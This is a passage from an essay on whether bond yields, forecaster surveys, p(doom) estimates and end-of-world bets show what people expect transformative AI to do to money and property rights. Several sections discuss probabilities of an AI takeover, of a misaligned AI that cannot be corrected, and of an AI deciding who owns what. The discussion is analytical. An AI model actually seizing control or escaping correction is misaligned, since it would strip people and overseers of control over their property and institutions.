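The pattern may not hold for AI in general. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) adds open-weight models to the sample, which then includes 23 open models and 24 closed ones. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. Pooling all the releases gives an effect of roughly zero.

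The rise may have occurred because open models let more companies invest in AI, so more of them want to borrow. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger, which would fit the 2023 argument. But Andrews and Farboodi's most striking result was a difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts closer and those that moved them further away, and Björkegren finds no clear difference. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, their result still holds but is weaker. With so few releases and so much other news, it would be unwise to infer beliefs about the end of property rights from either study.

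### A race to own wealth before AI arrives

Interest rates could also rise because people expect ownership to matter more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over paid work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore race to accumulate wealth beforehand. Owning capital becomes so valuable that they accept low returns on it, while borrowers have to offer them much higher interest. One-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

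If investors believed that whoever is rich at the transition stays rich, they might race to build wealth before it, which would push up real yields. The 10-year real yield is roughly an average of the one-year real rates that investors expect over the decade. If they expected eight years at 2% and two years at 10% during such a race, the yield would be about 3.6%. In 2026 it is 2.95%, so investors either don't expect such a race by 2036 or think it unlikely.

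Maresca has since shown in a 2026 paper that the opposite is possible (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In the model, households differ in what they own, and AI replaces most labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca therefore advises caution about treating long-term bond yields as forecasts of transformative AI.

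Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds another reason for caution, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would matter less to people in the future. But if AI creates new things to buy, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar might be worth more after the transition than before. People would then save more, and interest rates could fall. Trammell's point that people keep inventing new things to want would thus weaken both the case for expecting high interest rates and the case for expecting money to lose its use.

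Low yields are fairly good evidence that investors don't expect AI to make nearly everyone much richer soon, or to kill them. They are weaker evidence that investors don't expect a few owners to gain while everyone else loses. Savers who expected that would want safe bonds, which would push yields down, unless they also thought the winners would stop honouring those bonds.

### Why a fear of rupture might not reach prices

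#### Investors who have not considered the question

Chow and colleagues assume that bond prices reflect the available information, because anyone who knows better can make money by trading. They give the example of the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed in 1954 that lithium producers' shares had risen 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests. He correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium, which was secret at the time.

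Investors pay attention to stories about AI. In February 2026, an essay by Citrini that described a scenario of mass unemployment among office workers by 2028 spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time. But investors are familiar with the risk that a company will lose customers. Hardly anyone who trades Treasury bonds has seen a new power cancel all of them, and millions of French savers overlooked a similar risk when they lent to the Tsar.

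Many of the largest buyers of long-term bonds have little reason to consider the risk that a sudden transition to superintelligence would void financial claims. If it voided both a pension fund's bonds and the pensions the fund owed, the fund would have no shortfall, even though its pensioners would receive nothing. Its managers can therefore ignore the risk without neglecting their job. Other investors could correct bond prices, but only if they stood to gain.

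#### Bets that nobody could collect

The 2023 essay recommends that people who expect transformative AI soon sell long-term bonds short. A fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if yields rose by 3 percentage points. The actual rise since 2022 would have reduced such a fund's value by about 28%, before interest and inflation adjustments, so the bet has done well, though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

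The trade works as a bet on rupture only if other investors become frightened first. The investor would have to close the position, get paid, and spend the money on something useful before financial claims failed. If they failed overnight, her winnings would be void too. Insurance against an American default has the same problem, because the bank that sold it would have to survive and pay. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this problem for an AI that kills everyone suddenly, and it also arises if money stops being useful. Two individuals can get around it by having the sceptic pay first, but the bond market has no such arrangement.

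Borrowing comes closest to it, since the borrower gets her money at the start. If she could borrow $100 for 30 years at the government's real rate of 2.97%, with nothing to pay until the end, she would then owe about $241 in today's money. If she believed in a 5% annual hazard rate, she would expect to repay only 21% of that on average, or about $52.

| | Selling long bonds short | Borrowing and spending now |
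|---|---|---|
| Investors become worried years before claims fail | A gain, if she is paid and spends it in time | A gain, because she never repays |
| Claims fail overnight | Winnings become void | The same gain |
| Claims never fail | Probably a loss | She repays $241 |

Someone who expects a sudden transition to superintelligence to wipe out debts has a reason to borrow heavily now. But lenders want collateral or monthly payments from income, and they would stop lending to her long before she could move the price of government debt. She would also need to be sure that her own debt would be wiped out, because a new ruler might cancel what savers are owed and still collect what borrowers owe.

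If bond and share prices show no sign of either outcome, that is much weaker evidence against the end of financial claims than against rapid growth. An investor who foresees 30% growth can bet on it and enjoy the winnings, but one who foresees the end of financial claims has little to gain from trading on that forecast.

#### Believers who keep their savings

Someone who expects a rupture may still own bonds and shares, because they pay out in the futures where she needs the money. Suppose she has $1 million to divide between the next decade and the one after. She cares equally about both, earns no interest, and values an extra dollar half as much when she has twice as much to spend. If she is certain that her claims will survive, she saves $500,000 for the second decade. If she thinks they have a 50% chance of surviving, she still saves $333,000, and at 10% she saves $91,000.

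Her fear affects prices because she now saves a third less. If many people did the same, interest rates would have to rise. So only the interest rate savers demand is evidence of whether they expect their claims to last, not the large amount of money in bonds and pension funds.

An investor's choice between bonds and shares reveals even less. Like the buyers of Anthropic's shares, she can ignore a rupture that would void both and compare only what each would pay without one. So even a huge rise in AI shares relative to bonds would not show how likely investors think such a rupture is.

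## What forecasters and economists have estimated

Surveys avoid one of the problems with market prices, because a forecaster can be right without having to collect any winnings. But no major survey or forecasting site appears to have asked whether money, government bonds, shares or property rights would stop functioning after advanced AI. Musk's date of 2036 for the end of money may be the closest thing to a direct forecast, but he gives no probability for it. The published estimates cover related matters, such as growth, inequality and the chance of an AI takeover.

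### What Metaculus users expect after AGI

In July 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened *Five Years After AGI*, a series of 33 questions. Unless a question says otherwise, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. The question closest to Lermen's worry is *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power*, by the user will_aldred (2024). The table gives the forecasts for it and some related questions. The figure for basic income comes from a copy of the site's questions at Longterm Wiki.

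| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 2% | 140 | Metaculus, August 2025 |
| An AI company is a military power | 6% | 59 | will_aldred, November 2025 |
| There is a universal basic income | 35% | 94 | Longterm Wiki, April 2026 |
| Gini coefficient for American incomes | 0.48 | 24 | Metaculus, March 2025 |
| Wealth of the world's richest person | $1.45 trillion | 32 | Metaculus, July 2025 |

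In July 2026, Metaculus users expected about 40% of American adults to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% now. They expected superintelligence to arrive 28 months after the first weak form of AGI, with a range from 8 months to almost ten years. That range covers both a sudden transition and a fairly slow one.

These forecasters expect large changes, but the questions on incomes and wealth make sense only if people still measure both in money. Someone who expected every existing share to become void would have no number to enter. The chance of concentrated control could also be higher than the 6% given for a military power, because a government could be in control, or a company could exert control without an army.

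Small groups of volunteers made most of these forecasts, some well over a year ago. Metaculus rewards accuracy with points, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) quotes a warning that the site is probably too optimistic about extinction, because forecasters who correctly predicted it would not be alive to benefit. This bias should be weaker in forecasts about whether financial claims will become void, since the forecasters would survive that outcome.

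A direct question would not be hard to write: five years after AGI, has the government made every payment on time for a specific Treasury bond issued before AGI, and does a payment still buy a stated basket of goods?

### What economists expect from rapid progress

The best survey of economists is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It also surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have very good records in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. Only about 3% of invited experts completed it.

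Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents then forecast the American economy, both overall and on the assumption of rapid progress:

| Group | Number of people | Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth in the late 2040s | Growth if progress is rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
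|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 52 | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 401 | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Even assuming rapid AI progress, no group's median forecast comes near the 30% growth that some AI researchers discuss. Economists mostly attributed this to delays. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity substantially, and power stations and data centres take years to build.

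Growth of this size would change the prices of financial claims without making them worthless. If real interest rates started at 2.5% and rose as much as growth, the economists' extra percentage point of growth would cut the price of a 30-year inflation-linked zero-coupon bond by about 25%. The AI experts' extra 2.3 points would cut it by about half.

Economists also expected rapid progress to raise the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of American households from 71% to 80% by 2050, and to lower workers' share of income from 55% to 45%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* notes that the wealth share last reached 80% in 1939. These forecasts are closest to the view that ownership will matter more than before, but Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, argues for a much stronger version of that view with Patel.

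The survey asked about economic indicators such as growth, employment and inequality, so respondents who expected institutions to break down had to express that through one of these indicators. One economist wrote that loss of control over AI could destroy "most of human civilization", and entered this as growth falling to zero. Some of the people who forecast the fastest growth wrote that the United States might no longer exist. The median growth forecast would also barely change if one economist in ten were certain that all financial claims would be void.

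### How likely people think an AI takeover is

In a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, an 11% chance that most people would die because of one, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Lists of "p(doom)" (the chance of an AI catastrophe) tend to give his figure as about 50%.

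Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. For a saver, the gap between these figures matters most, because it implies that most people would survive about half of the possible takeovers, under an AI that could decide whether their bonds and shares were still valid.

Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into parts. Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ the chance that it is misaligned when it does. An AI that starts out with good goals can still end in disaster if nobody can correct them later, and p₄ is the chance of that. Then

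p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four are 50%, the first term is 12.5% and the second 6.25%, so p(doom) is about 19%. The two economists know of no survey that has asked experts for the four parts. They chose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's published p(doom), and warn readers not to attribute the parts to those people. Their values also give the chance of a takeover, which is p₁p₂:

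| Values chosen to match the p(doom) of | AI takeover | Doom | Takeover without doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 63% | 48% | 15% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| Elon Musk | 80% | 15% | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The values for Bengio and Musk give a similar chance of doom but very different prospects for an owner. With Musk's, people would probably survive, with a well-meaning AI deciding who gets what. Growiec and Prettner show how much would then depend on the AI's exact goals. An AI that cared only about the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same amount, making a large shareholding useless. One that cared only about total consumption would have no reason to equalise fortunes or protect them.

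They also think that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If so, humans would lose control over property law at about the same time that growth ruined long-term bonds. The claim seems too strong to me as a general rule, since people could delegate most business decisions to AI and still write the laws, but competition between companies and countries would push toward a takeover.

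The AI Futures Project presents the futures in *AI 2027* as stories. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, share prices soar and billionaires become trillionaires, but even the richest tycoon ranks below the members of an Oversight Committee. Neither ending leaves owners alive with void financial claims. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 70%.

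### Why economists' and AI forecasters' numbers differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are for different dates. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance by 2030, while the median answer in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. A constant chance of 3% a year fits both estimates, giving 14% after five years and almost 50% by the end of 2047. The Metaculus median for transformative AI, which Growiec and Prettner give as 2032, does disagree with both, because it implies a chance of about 11% a year.

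The estimates also concern different levels of AI. The survey's rapid scenario describes what AI *can* do, and respondents could assume that companies would be slow to use it. Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 is about superintelligence, which is more capable still. An economist who expects 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario might give a much higher figure for superintelligence, but the survey didn't include that question.

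Even so, economists disagree about AI's economic effects as well as about definitions. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% came from each person's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each level was. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people broadly agree on the economics and disagree about how AI will progress. The 0.3% is probably too low, because two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured AI with different capabilities, but it would have to be far too low for Cunningham's claim to hold for this group.

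The survey may also have missed people with the most extreme views, and it displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled answers towards past values. Beliefs about AI were also changing. When the institute put some of the same questions to a separate panel in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, though growth forecasts for the rapid scenario hardly differed between the two. Both surveys ended before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

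In a 2025 study, Field found that AI experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts in the first camp give low estimates of p(doom), and part of the difference reflects how familiar each expert is with the main arguments on AI safety. The distinction between tool and agent probably matters for property too, since a tool has an owner who can be sued.

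### A probability built from parts

Without a direct forecast, the best alternative is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a rupture. The table does this for a sceptic and a believer. Each row assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened. "Void" includes cases where the owners are dead.

| Step | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at most tasks by the end of 2030 | 14% (published) | 80% (assumed) |
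| The transition to superintelligence is sudden | 5% (published) | 60% (published) |
| One actor gets far ahead of all others | 30% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
| Most existing claims become void | 20% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |
| **All four** | **0.04%** | **30%** |

The 14% is the economists' average for rapid progress. The 5% is the low end of Assadi's range for a software intelligence explosion, and the 60% is Forethought's estimate of the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Neither Assadi nor Forethought was answering exactly the question in the table, so even the published inputs are approximate. The believer's 80% is meant for someone who finds Aschenbrenner's dates convincing.

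The believer's result is about 700 times the sceptic's. If the sceptic accepted the believer's 80% for AI by 2030, her answer would rise only to 0.24%. If she also accepted the 60% for a sudden transition, it would rise to 2.9%. The two would then agree about the speed of AI progress but still differ tenfold about old claims, because they disagree about the last two steps. I know of no published estimates for those steps, and more surveys about when AI will arrive would not settle this disagreement.

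Yudkowsky has criticised this kind of calculation as the "multiple-stage fallacy". Splitting an event into many steps and giving each a modest probability can make almost anything look unlikely, especially if the probabilities don't assume that the earlier steps have happened. That mistake would be easy to make here. A sudden transition makes a six-month lead worth much more, so the chance that one actor gets far ahead should be higher in the table than it would be for AI in general. A sceptic who put that chance at 30% without considering this should probably raise it.

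The table also leaves out slower routes, such as a company that gradually acquires most of the world's computing power. Suppose the sceptic thinks that a gradual transition has a 10% chance of leaving one actor in control, and that this actor has a 10% chance of voiding old claims. That adds 0.13 percentage points, about three times her figure for the sudden route. If the believer uses 30% and 50% for the same steps, the slow route adds about 5 percentage points to her 30%. All four inputs are assumed, but they suggest that for someone who doubts a sudden transition, gradual concentration is the larger risk to her claims.

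### A bet that pays the pessimist first

People who disagree about whether AI will end the world can bet on it if the sceptic pays first, so that the other side can use the money before the predicted catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, which Caplan describes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

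Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if the chance of the world ending is above 50%. If he discounts future money by 2.5% a year for reasons other than that risk, a chance above 31% is enough. Caplan sees the arrangement mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet.

In 2026 Caplan made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date as in the first bet. Caplan notes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that his money will now double in less than four years. If the world survives, Colbourn will have borrowed at a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. At the same 2.5% discount rate, he comes out ahead only if the chance of doom is above about 45%.

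Neither bet accounts for a transition that makes financial claims worthless but leaves people alive. Under Yudkowsky's terms, Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if every bond and share is void by then. The terms provide for a replacement if the consumer price index is abolished, but not for dollars losing all their value.

The same design could easily be adapted to bet on whether financial claims survive. An optimist could pay $100 now, and the pessimist would owe $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2035 only if a particular Treasury bond was still paying and the money could still buy food. If claims had become void, the pessimist would owe nothing, so nobody would have to collect a debt through a court that no longer worked.

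Such a bet is an unsecured loan, so the optimist has to trust the pessimist to have $200 left in 2035. A pessimist who takes her own forecast seriously may spend everything before then. If she sets the money aside, she gets no benefit from being paid first. The arrangement works between two well-known people with reputations to protect and $100 at stake, but strangers seem unlikely to make such bets for sums large enough to reveal much about what they believe.

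Caplan has another bet, for $5,000, with Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the deadline as the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins if the economy either booms or collapses, but $5,000 might be a trivial sum after a boom and impossible to spend after a collapse.

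Caplan also says he has never met anyone expecting doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. This is weak evidence that such people are less certain than they sound. Few lenders would give them the money, and a person who puts the chance of doom at 30% would still owe the debt in the other 70% of cases.
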